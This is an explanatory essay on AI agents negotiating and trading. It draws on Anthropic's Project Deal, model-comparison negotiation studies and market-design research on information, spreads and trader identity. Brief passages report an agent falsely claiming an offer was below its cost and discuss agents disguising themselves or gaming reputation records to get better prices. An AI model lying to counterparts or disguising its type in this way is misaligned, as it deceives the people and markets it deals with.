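In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long market for 69 employees of its San Francisco office, with Claude agents doing all the buying and selling. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes how Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend and posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting its owner.

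Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and the same belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants didn't learn which market was real, or that the models differed, until they finished a survey.

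A person's Opus agent and Haiku agent had the same information, so differences in their results came from the models. Anthropic compared prices for the same item across all 782 deals in the four markets. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. People also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. In one case, a broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

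The price estimates are imprecise. Based on their p-values, the seller's advantage could plausibly be from about 25 cents to $5, and the buyer's from about 50 cents to $4.40. Anthropic notes that the estimates are too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising deals, since only completed deals have a price.

Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on average. These averages could hide some unfairness if the two sides are buyer and seller, because a model that did well in both roles would get ratings on both sides of the midpoint, which would cancel out. Participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance could easily produce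 that split, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate preference. Participants could also compare all four outcomes side by side, whereas the owner of a real agent sees only one.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their initial asking prices were about $26 higher. After adjusting for that, the difference was about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which could also be chance.

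Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel published in September, had agents trade books for employees in six offices. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions. The agents fell short mainly because they knew too little about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books matched its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), adds that agents told to be tough did slightly better, while some cooperative agents accepted books their owners liked less so that everyone would take one home.

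Project Deal's participants were colleagues, some of whom asked their agents to be nice, and half the deals were for $12 or less. Agents selling cars to strangers would have more reason to exploit an advantage, and their customers would have more reason to check the result. Both models also came from the same developer, so the experiment can't show how models from different companies compare.

### Evidence from other models

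*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had already found a similar pattern with older models. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, haggled with each other over 50 real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller saw an estimated wholesale cost. Sellers therefore had the same information advantage whichever models were playing.

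In a test of six sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, larger versions got better prices both as buyers and as sellers. In the main experiment, the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. The average discounts won by the best and worst buyers differed by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while the gap between the best and worst sellers was 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. Against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators tested, weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than a second copy of DeepSeek-R1 did, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. These last figures cover only 39 negotiations per pairing and mostly reflect house sales, since the average price was about $1.4 million.

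Some losses in that experiment came from agents breaking their owners' instructions. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to pay more than its owner's budget about 12% of the time, and as a seller it accepted less than the wholesale cost about 8% of the time. For most of the stronger models, both rates were below 3%.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A supplier and a retailer negotiated how many units the retailer would buy and what it would pay. The retailer knew whether demand would be high or low, while the supplier knew only that the two were equally likely. The table shows the retailer's share of the gains when two OpenAI models played each role.

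| | GPT-5-mini buying | GPT-5.2 buying |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini selling | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 selling | 35.2% | 37.9% |

The stronger model did better in either role. Upgrading the buyer raised its result by 10.4 points against the weaker seller but only 2.7 against the stronger one. Upgrading the seller lowered the buyer's result by 6.7 points when the buyer was the weaker model and 14.4 when it was the stronger one, so the seller's model again mattered more. When the two models faced each other, negotiations lasted almost half a round longer with GPT-5.2 selling than with GPT-5-mini selling.

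A model's general ability was a poor guide to its share of the gains when the two sides came from different developers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% of the gains when selling to other companies' flagship models, and GPT-5.2 kept 43%. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, kept only 27%. When Qwen3-Max negotiated with itself, the buyer got 91%, which suggests that it concedes unusually easily when selling. Liang and Xu tested no Claude models, so their results don't contradict Project Deal, but they limit how far it generalises. A customer who picks the model with the highest score on a general index may still get a poor negotiator.

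Instructions about the loss from delay mattered more than the choice of model. Each agent was told how much of the deal's value it and its counterpart would lose with every extra round. In the negotiations between OpenAI models, buyers got about 67% of the gains when they lost 10% a round and sellers lost 60%, and about 26% when the figures were reversed. In Project Deal, by contrast, instructing agents to be tough had little effect. The results probably differ because both OpenAI agents knew these figures, so a seller who lost more by waiting knew that the buyer would lose less. In Project Deal, sellers weren't told when a buyer had been instructed to be tough.

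Instructions may also matter more when people write them to win. Liang and Xu describe a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that took part in 182,812 negotiations. Prompting strategy strongly influenced the results.

The weakest models, meaning the oldest or smallest from each company, also agreed to money-losing contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the flagships. Every agent had been instructed to refuse such deals. An owner could prevent these losses with a few lines of ordinary code that check the profit before the agent accepts.

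*TERMS-Bench* (2026), which tested 13 models against six types of simulated counterpart, also found that the model explained two to eight times as much of the variation in bargaining behaviour as the type of counterpart did. All 13 models took more of the gains as sellers than as buyers, though they closed slightly fewer deals as sellers.

### The same model, different facts

In theory, a trader earns much more if it knows the other side's limit. Suppose a seller with a cost of $20 can name one price, which the buyer must accept or refuse. The seller knows only that the most the buyer will pay is equally likely to be anywhere from $20 to $100. Its best price is $60, which half of all buyers accept, so it earns an average of $20 and buyers gain an average of $10. If the seller knew each buyer's limit, it would charge just under it and sell every time, earning $40 on average and leaving buyers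 with almost no gain.

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, use such information. Copies of the same model played both sides. In one game, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a single item. In the two-message version, the first agent named a price and the second accepted or refused.

For all ten models, a seller that made the offer earned more when it knew the buyer's exact limit than when both agents knew only that some price would suit them both, whether or not the buyer knew the seller's cost. When the buyer made the offer, giving the exact figures only to the seller left the seller no better off, or worse off, for nine of the ten models, because a seller that can only accept or refuse has little use for the buyer's limit.

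When both agents knew everything and the negotiation had only two messages, the order of play almost entirely determined how the gains were split. GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gains if they went first and 0.4% if they went second. With six messages, these shares were 74.5% and 32.6%.

Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask. Everyone knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. The researchers gave the exact values and costs to the buyers only, the sellers only, or everyone. With all four models tested, the sellers' share of the gains fell when only the buyers had these figures and rose when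 only the sellers had them. A larger share could still mean less money if the group completed fewer trades.

### When telling everyone lowers the total

In that test, giving both sides the exact figures lowered total gains for the GPT models and Grok but raised them for Gemini. In the main auction experiment, which covered ten models and 30 markets, doing so lowered total gains for nine models. The table shows total gains as a percentage of the maximum possible.

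| Model | Everyone knows the rankings | Everyone knows exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Knowing each other's figures can stop a buyer and seller from making a trade that would benefit both. Suppose a buyer values an item at $80 and the seller's cost is $40. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid $65 and the seller ask $55, and they would trade at $60. If both know, each may try to take most of the gain, with the buyer bidding $45 and the seller asking $75, and they don't trade. Erdogan and colleagues found that sellers of every model asked for more above their costs once they had the exact figures, and that buyers of nine models bid further below their values. The losses were greatest where each trade offered large gains. Agents could not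 revise their prices, so the losses might be smaller in a market that let them try again.

In a third game, two agents bartered goods. With only two kinds of goods, a capable model could find the best swap if it knew which kind the other side preferred, and exact values mainly helped it demand more. When GPT-6 Sol also had the exact values, its total gains fell from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%. Total gains for GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper model, rose from 68.9% to 79.0%, because it had been missing good swaps. Total gains also fell for the newer Grok model and Claude Opus 5.5, but rose for the older Grok model and Claude Sonnet 5. With ten kinds of goods, where good swaps are harder to find, exact values raised total gains for nine of the ten models.

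Exact figures also prevented some mistakes. In the single-item game, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing price in 8 of 90 negotiations when it knew nothing about the other side, in 5 of 90 when it knew that a profitable price existed, and never when it had the exact figures. It always knew its own limit, so the extra information made up for weak reasoning. All the models ran at a low reasoning setting and the games were artificial, so these results are better evidence of each effect's direction than of its size in a real market.

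### Information that an agent doesn't use

An agent can know what its counterpart wants and still gain nothing from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of the open model Qwen3-235B negotiate a car sale. The contract had ten terms, such as price, vehicle type, colour and warranty, and each agent privately cared about some more than others. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to neither agent, one or both, and ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement. A score of 0 means an agent did no better than walking away, and 1 means it got its ideal contract.

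| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller's own score fell, though possibly by chance, and more negotiations ended without a deal. If the scores cover only completed deals, as they do in the paper's other experiment, counting each failure as zero cuts the informed seller's average from about 0.39 to 0.31 and leaves the buyer's almost unchanged.

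In their reasoning, the agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly by the middle of the negotiation, but they then tended to offer what the other side wanted without asking for anything in return. A seller that knows its buyer badly wants the SUV could agree to it in exchange for a higher price, but sellers that gave up their own preferred vehicle type or interior got about the same price as sellers that didn't. The first price named predicted the final price much better than how much either agent cared about price.

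Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to state what they would give and what they wanted back before each offer. Among agents that had the lists, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they reached were no more efficient. Qwen3-235B is a 2025 model, and stronger models may use the same list better. Several models that Erdogan and colleagues tested did exploit exact figures, but most of their games involved a single price or two kinds of goods, not a ten-term contract.

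### Is a stronger negotiator an informed trader?

Opus 4.5 wasn't an informed trader in Project Deal, because it knew no more than Haiku about what the bicycle was worth.

A fixed price would show the difference between having better information and being better at haggling. If a seller posts a price of $60 and refuses to haggle, a buyer that has learned the frame is cracked still benefits because it can decline, while a buyer that is only better at haggling gets the same deal as everyone else.

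A market maker that sells to an informed trader ends up worse off than if it hadn't traded, whereas the owner of a weaker negotiator usually still gains from the deal, though less. Someone who would have paid $80 for the bicycle and pays $64 instead of $60 has no reason to stop buying. Stronger negotiators therefore shouldn't make a market unravel the way informed traders can, provided that weaker agents stay within their owners' limits, which Qwen2.5-7B often failed to do.

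A more capable agent can also gain an information advantage during the conversation, by learning the other side's limit rather than more about the product. Zhu and colleagues found that sellers sometimes asked for the buyer's budget early on, and that many buyers revealed it despite instructions not to unless necessary. The sellers then raised their offers towards the budget, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyers accepted.

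An agent may also get false information from a conversation. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling an item that cost it $22.40 to a GPT-5.1 agent that valued it at $26.60. The seller falsely claimed that an offer of $25 was below its cost, and the buyer, in its private reasoning, took this as evidence that the cost was higher. The buyer stopped at $26, the seller refused, and both missed a profitable deal.

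Better reasoning about the product counts as information, as when only one model notices rust in the photographs of the bicycle. In a market such as Kalshi, where a taker can't haggle, better forecasting is one of the few ways a stronger model can help its owner. Galanis's stronger models profited without haggling. So a stronger model is an "informed trader" if it judges value better, but not if it only bargains better.

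The two advantages also depend on each other. In Liang and Xu's game the buyer had private information about demand, yet when copies of the same OpenAI model negotiated with each other, the buyer got only 38% to 42% of the gains. The car experiment suggests that information does little for an agent that can't bargain. The most useful test would give the same information to a strong model and a weak one and compare how much each gains. Erdogan and colleagues paired different models under different disclosure rules, but they averaged the results over both roles, so they don't show which model gained more.

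### Would competition shrink the gap?

The buyer and seller of the bicycle have $40 to divide. Suppose a weak buyer's agent wins 40% of it and a strong one wins 50%. The weak agent pays $64 and the strong one pays $60, so the weaker model costs its owner $4. Now suppose a second seller has an identical bicycle and would accept $45. Neither agent needs to pay the first seller more than $45, which leaves only $5 to haggle over. The weak agent pays $43 and the strong one pays $42.50, a difference of 50 cents.

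Some indirect evidence suggests that buyers do better when they have alternatives. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models on a benchmark whose buyer score combined savings with whether the buyer got the product it wanted. The average score was 8% to 9% lower when the seller had a monopoly, leaving the buyer no alternatives, than in otherwise similar markets. For some models, the drop was no larger than the normal variation between runs. The benchmark didn't test whether alternatives help weak models more than strong ones. Model size predicted results poorly, and GPT-3.5 scored about as well as GPT-4o.

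The benefit of having more sellers depends on agents comparing offers, which many don't do well. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, several models almost always took the first offer they received. An agent that does this pays the monopoly price no matter how many sellers there are. The owner's software could collect several offers before showing any to the model, so that the model can't accept the first one before the others arrive.

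Competition can also favour the stronger agent if only that agent takes advantage of it. In Project Deal, an Opus seller listed a lab-grown ruby for $60, and several buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer haggled it down to $35. Opus kept its advantage even though the market had 69 agents and more than 500 items. Most of the items had no close substitute, though, so buyers had few alternatives. A market in identical goods would better test whether competition reduces the stronger agent's advantage.

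Developers are starting to train agents for competitive markets. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) notes that earlier methods used reinforcement learning on one-to-one bargaining. An agent that has practised only such deals may never have learned to mention a rival's offer. The paper proposes a method for a seller that negotiates with several buyers at once and has to find out who will pay most as well as push up the price. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) ran a tournament in a simulated freight market to measure how much agents lose when their training rewards closing deals in isolation and they then face rivals and scarcity. Because the prices are synthetic, the tournament can rank agent designs but can't predict real losses.

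## Quoting different prices to different kinds of agent

A negotiating agent can quote each counterpart a different price, but a market maker on an open order book can't, because anyone may accept its quotes. It would often like to, since some groups of customers cost it far more than others.

### One market or two

Suppose 200 traders each want to trade one share, which is worth $90 or $110 as before. 100 of them come through a retail app, and 5 of those are informed. The other 100 come through a professional trading desk, and 35 of those are informed.

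| | Informed share | Break-even half-spread |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 20% | $2.00 |
| App traders only | 5% | $0.50 |
| Desk traders only | 35% | $3.50 |

At the common half-spread of $2, market makers gain $150 from the app traders and lose $150 to the desk traders. Separate prices end that subsidy, so each app trader saves $1.50 and each desk trader pays $1.50 more.

If the 65 uninformed desk traders will pay no more than $3, they leave, and their market closes as in the earlier closure example. The 200 traders, including the informed ones, are then $195 worse off in total, because each of the 65 has given up a trade worth $3 to them.

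One market maker can separate the groups without the others' agreement. If it can recognise app traders, it can offer them $1.50 while the other market makers charge $2. It collects $142.50 from the uninformed app traders, loses $42.50 to the five informed ones, and keeps $100. The other market makers are left with only desk traders and have to charge $3.50.

If several firms can recognise app traders, they will undercut each other until the half-spread falls to 50 cents. If only one firm can, it only has to quote a half-spread below $3.50, and the app traders may pay more than they did when nobody could recognise them. So an agent gains from being known as uninformed when market makers compete for its orders. A sole counterpart has no reason to pass on the saving, and it can charge more if it also learns that the agent has to trade today.

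### Small investors' orders

US stockbrokers send most small investors' orders to wholesalers, trading firms that fill the orders themselves instead of passing them to an exchange. Wholesalers usually give a slightly better price than the best exchange quote, and they often also pay the broker, an arrangement known as payment for order flow. They want these orders because few small investors are informed.

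*The Retail Execution Quality Landscape* (Dyhrberg, Shkilko and Werner, 2023) estimates that wholesalers save small investors close to a billion dollars a month. But that saving is measured against exchange quotes, which may be wider because wholesalers divert these orders. In the example, a firm that charges app traders $1.50 seems to save them $2 against the exchange's $3.50. They paid only $2 before the firm arrived, so the real saving is 50 cents.

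Wholesalers also seem to keep much of the benefit. Global Trading's *Who's More Competitive* reports a US Securities and Exchange Commission calculation of the spread as a percentage of the cost of adverse selection. Wholesalers collected 167% of that cost on small investors' orders. Market makers on exchanges collected 72% and probably made up the rest from exchange rebates. At 167%, a wholesaler in the example would charge app traders about 83 cents, which is far less than $2 but more than the 50 cents their orders cost.

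The commission proposed making firms compete for each of these orders, then withdrew the proposal in June 2025. *Payment for Order Flow* (2023) reports that two firms handle 60% of small investors' trades in shares, and two handle 60% in options. According to the paper, a broker charges every wholesaler the same rate for a given type of order, so the broker has no reason to choose a wholesaler with worse prices. Dyhrberg and colleagues also argue that wholesalers don't appear to have much market power.

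Researchers disagree more about the harm to everyone else. Adadurov and colleagues describe a model by Battalio and Holden in which wholesalers keep the orders they can easily identify as uninformed and pass on the rest, so the exchange receives a higher share of informed orders. In *Let the Payment for Order Flow Debate Begin*, Hitesh Mittal claims the practice has widened exchange spreads by 25%. Mittal runs a firm that sells trading software to large investors, who would benefit if small investors' orders returned to the exchanges.

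Other models predict that diverting small investors' orders helps. In *Siphoned apart* (Baldauf, Mollner and Yueshen, 2024), market makers worry about inventory rather than informed traders, and banning the separation of small investors' orders lowers total welfare and can make trading more expensive for everyone. *Order routing and market quality: Who benefits from internalization?* reaches a similar conclusion when market makers dislike risk, and in that case even informed small investors prefer wholesalers.

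*Discussion* (Wang, 2025) summarises less favourable results. In a model by Lee and Wang, separating traders by how informed they are lowers total welfare when informed traders are a small enough share of the market. Mollner finds that sending the least informed orders off the exchange is inefficient, because another way of dividing orders would help some traders and hurt none. Whether diverting orders does harm therefore depends on how much of the exchange's spread compensates for informed trading and how much for inventory risk.

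Wholesalers could start giving AI agents' accounts worse prices than other customers of the same broker, though this is inference. They would have reason to if agents on strong models began to trade ahead of price moves. They might do so even if the agents had no useful information, because a thousand copies of one model all buying at once would leave a wholesaler with a large, risky position.

### Client tiers

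Currency dealers sort their clients into tiers and quote each tier its own prices. Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading* that it can be a mistake to drive away a well-informed tier with wide spreads, as a dealer might be expected to do. HSBC, the bank where Barzykin works, helped fund the research.

Suppose a dealer holds $10 million more in euros than it wants and sells $1 million of them to a client whose purchases tend to come before price rises. The purchase gives the dealer a reason not to sell the rest cheaply. If the euro then rises by 30 basis points, the dealer misses a gain of $3,000 on the euros it sold, but the $9 million it still holds is worth $27,000 more.

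In a simulation by Barzykin and colleagues, the dealer's best response is to quote narrower spreads to ordinary clients and wider ones to the informed tier. It still offers informed clients attractive prices on small trades that reduce its own position. The researchers call this a "signal subscription", since the dealer accepts small losses in return for information that helps it manage the rest of its business. Informed clients lower the dealer's profit if it doesn't adjust its quotes for them, and adjusting limits the loss and reduces risk.

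The opposite advice applies to clients whose advantage is speed and whose signals are worth only a few basis points. They trade mainly when the dealer's quote is out of date, so the dealer learns little from their orders about where the price will go next. The dealer should quote defensively to them and widen its spread for ordinary clients too.

The model probably overstates how useful informed clients are, because it makes the price rise depend on the trade. If the euro would have risen anyway, the dealer would have made the $27,000 without selling anything. In that case, the dealer gains only information from the sale.

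Clients can also infer a dealer's position from its quotes. A dealer that wants to sell euros lowers both its bid and ask prices, and a client who notices can sell euros first and push the price down. Barzykin and colleagues find that the dealer should hide its position most from clients who read its quotes this way but seldom trade. An AI agent that asks ten dealers for prices and trades with one could easily look like such a client. If so, asking many dealers may get it worse quotes, though the paper doesn't test this.

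### Venues where traders sort themselves

Informed and uninformed traders can also separate into different markets without anyone identifying them. Dark pools are private markets that don't display their orders, and many match buyers with sellers at the middle of the exchange's quotes. Adadurov and colleagues describe a model by Haoxiang Zhu in which informed traders all want to buy or all want to sell, so many find nobody to trade with in the dark pool and go to the exchange. Uninformed traders' orders are more evenly split between buying and selling, so they usually fill.

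Adadurov and colleagues also cite evidence from Degryse and colleagues that dark trading raises price impact on exchanges, as one would expect if more of the informed orders go to exchanges. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) shows that a trader who leaves an order waiting in a dark pool gets worse prices than on an exchange, because the trader can't use a visible order book to judge who is likely to accept. As a result, some traders stop trading.

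In the prediction market model by Zang and colleagues, informed traders leave the order book for an automated market maker. Suppose a contract trades at 50 cents, and news is about to move its value to either 60 or 40 cents. Market makers on the order book have to post their quotes before the news. They would lose money by selling below 60 if the news is good or buying above 40 if it is bad, so they ask at least 60 and bid at most 40.

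Those prices leave informed traders no profit, but the automated market maker starts at 50 cents and raises its price gradually. If its operator has capped its loss at $693, as in the earlier example, informed traders can buy about 405 contracts for $223. On average, those contracts are worth $243 and the traders gain $20 at the operator's expense.

Uninformed traders arrive after the news and pay for much of this. Those who greatly overestimate the contract's value buy on the order book, where the maker holds the other side until the event settles. Those who overestimate it slightly buy from the automated market maker at a little over 60 cents, and these sales recover part of the automated market maker's loss.

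When traders shop for the best price, a larger automated market maker takes customers from the order book. If the book's makers can undercut each other, its spread widens, because the cost of posting quotes falls on fewer customers. If the book has only one maker, that maker narrows the spread to keep customers.

Other designs hide information about the trade itself. In the earlier example based on Nakamura, a market maker that can't reliably tell purchases from sales loses 40 cents a trade. The traders gain that 40 cents, so an uninformed trader loses $1.60 a share instead of $2, and an informed trader earns $8.40 instead of $8.

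A fee of 40 cents a trade would cover that loss and exactly cancel both gains. A market maker free to set its own prices would have the same effect by widening its spread from $3.20 back to $4. Hiding the direction of trades therefore saves traders money only while somebody subsidises them.

### What could reveal an agent's type

A trader's record is good evidence of whether it is informed. Zhai (2026), in *Public Trader Identity*, used data from Hyperliquid, where every order shows the sender's public wallet address. Zhai took the 2,314 wallets that placed at least 100 taker orders in ten days of July 2026 and ranked them by how far the price moved in their favour in the ten seconds after each trade.

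The ranking largely held over the next ten days, with a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean an identical order. The bottom 75% of wallets looked much alike. After the top 5% traded, the price moved in their favour by an average of 3.11 basis points, while the average spread in the three markets was between 0.20 and 0.62 basis points. Adding the activity of the top 10% to a standard forecast of the next second's price change raised the share of variation explained from 10.88% to 12.31%.

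The data don't show whether a person, a simple program or a language model controls a wallet, so we can only infer that this would work for AI agents. An agent that trades twice a month would leave too short a record to score. A record also becomes misleading when the owner switches the agent to a stronger model, and an owner can hold several wallets.

An agent can also reveal its type by announcing its plans. Hyperliquid lets traders place a large order that it splits into regular pieces, and everyone can see the order's direction, size and duration from the start. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) compared 465,000 of these orders with 4.3 million large orders that traders had split up without announcing them.

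The announced orders moved the price by about 10 basis points less than comparable unannounced ones, or roughly $9 on a typical $9,000 order. Their permanent effect on the price was also about 5 basis points smaller, which suggests that they carried less information. Traders chose whether to announce, so the two groups may differ in other ways. But among traders who had used both methods, announced orders also had a smaller permanent effect.

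An announcement is believable because an informed trader would give up profit by making one. Someone whose information will be public in ten minutes has no time to trade slowly in full view. In theory, traders who don't announce then look more informed and pay more, but Barone and Lillo did not detect this extra cost, perhaps because announced orders are a small share of trading.

Barone and Lillo also found little sign of anyone trading ahead of the announced orders, unlike in the earlier pension fund example. The number of traders who know about an order seems to matter. They cite a study by Battalio and colleagues of institutions that sent pieces of large orders to electronic trading firms. Each piece got a better price, but the whole order cost more because the firms quickly worked out that the pieces belonged to a larger order. On Hyperliquid, everyone learns of the order at once and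 can compete to fill it.

The name of the model behind an agent would be weaker evidence of how well informed the agent is, though this too is inference. A small, old model is unlikely to forecast better than the market, but it could still place an order for someone with inside information. Model names would be more useful for recognising copies of the same model, since a market maker could treat a hundred purchases by one model as closer to a single opinion. But in a one-to-one deal like those in Project Deal, a seller that knew the buyer was running the weaker model could hold out for a higher price.

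### Posing as an uninformed agent

Separate prices give informed agents a reason to disguise themselves. In the example, an informed trader earns $9.50 a share in the app market and $6.50 in the desk market. If switching is free, informed desk traders will move to the app, which widens the spread there and narrows it at the desk. They stop when the two spreads are equal, after about 19 of the 35 have moved. Both half-spreads are then $2, the same as without separate prices.

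If the disguise costs $1 a share, only 13 move to the app. The half-spreads settle at about $1.60 for the app and $2.50 for the desk, and the desk market stays open even if its uninformed traders will pay no more than $3. As posing as a small investor gets harder, genuine small investors save more and the desk market comes closer to closing.

Agents can also manipulate a record like Zhai's. An agent whose trades come before 3-basis-point moves could bring its average down to 1 basis point by placing $2 of random trades for every informed dollar, though it would pay the spread and fees on those trades. It could also start again with a new wallet. An agent whose information will stay private for weeks could announce its order and pass as uninformed. Programs can probably do these things more easily than people, since varying the size and timing of a thousand small orders takes very little computation.

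Some informed traders can get the better prices without disguising themselves. The fraternity brothers who traded on the Bezos family's plans were presumably ordinary customers with small accounts, so a broker labeling its customers would have put them in the cheaper tier.

### Disclosure and anonymity rules

A rule giving every agent a permanent public identity would make disguises more expensive, since a new account would have no record and could be charged more until it built one. Uninformed agents with long records would probably get better prices. Informed traders in the example would earn $275 in total instead of $320, so fewer of them would pay for research, and prices would reflect less information.

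Research on human markets is mixed on whether more disclosure lowers trading costs. Adadurov and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Pagano and Röell that transparency makes trading cheaper for uninformed traders, but also a finding by Madhavan and colleagues that costs rose when the Toronto Stock Exchange began displaying its order book. They also describe models in which anonymity helps a market keep informed traders who would otherwise stop posting good quotes. The savings on Hyperliquid come from voluntary announcements, and Barone and Lillo caution that these savings don't show what would happen if an exchange made announcements mandatory.

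*SoK* (2026), a survey of private trading systems, describes a futures exchange design called FuturesMEX that publishes the price and size of every order but conceals traders' identities and positions. The aim is to prevent price discrimination, such as charging a trader more when others know they need to close a position.

Partial secrecy may be worse for a trader than either full secrecy or full disclosure. *Cryptographic Security Is Not Enough* (2026) found that Renegade, a dark pool designed for privacy, leaked whether its users wanted to buy or sell. If only a few firms exploit such a leak, the exposed traders are in the same position as the institutions in Battalio's study, whose orders only a few firms could see. A rule requiring agents to disclose their model or owner would therefore help uninformed agents most if every market maker received the information at the same time.

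A rule could also require one price for all, such as by using batch auctions. The app traders in the example would go back to paying $2, and the desk market would stay open at their expense.
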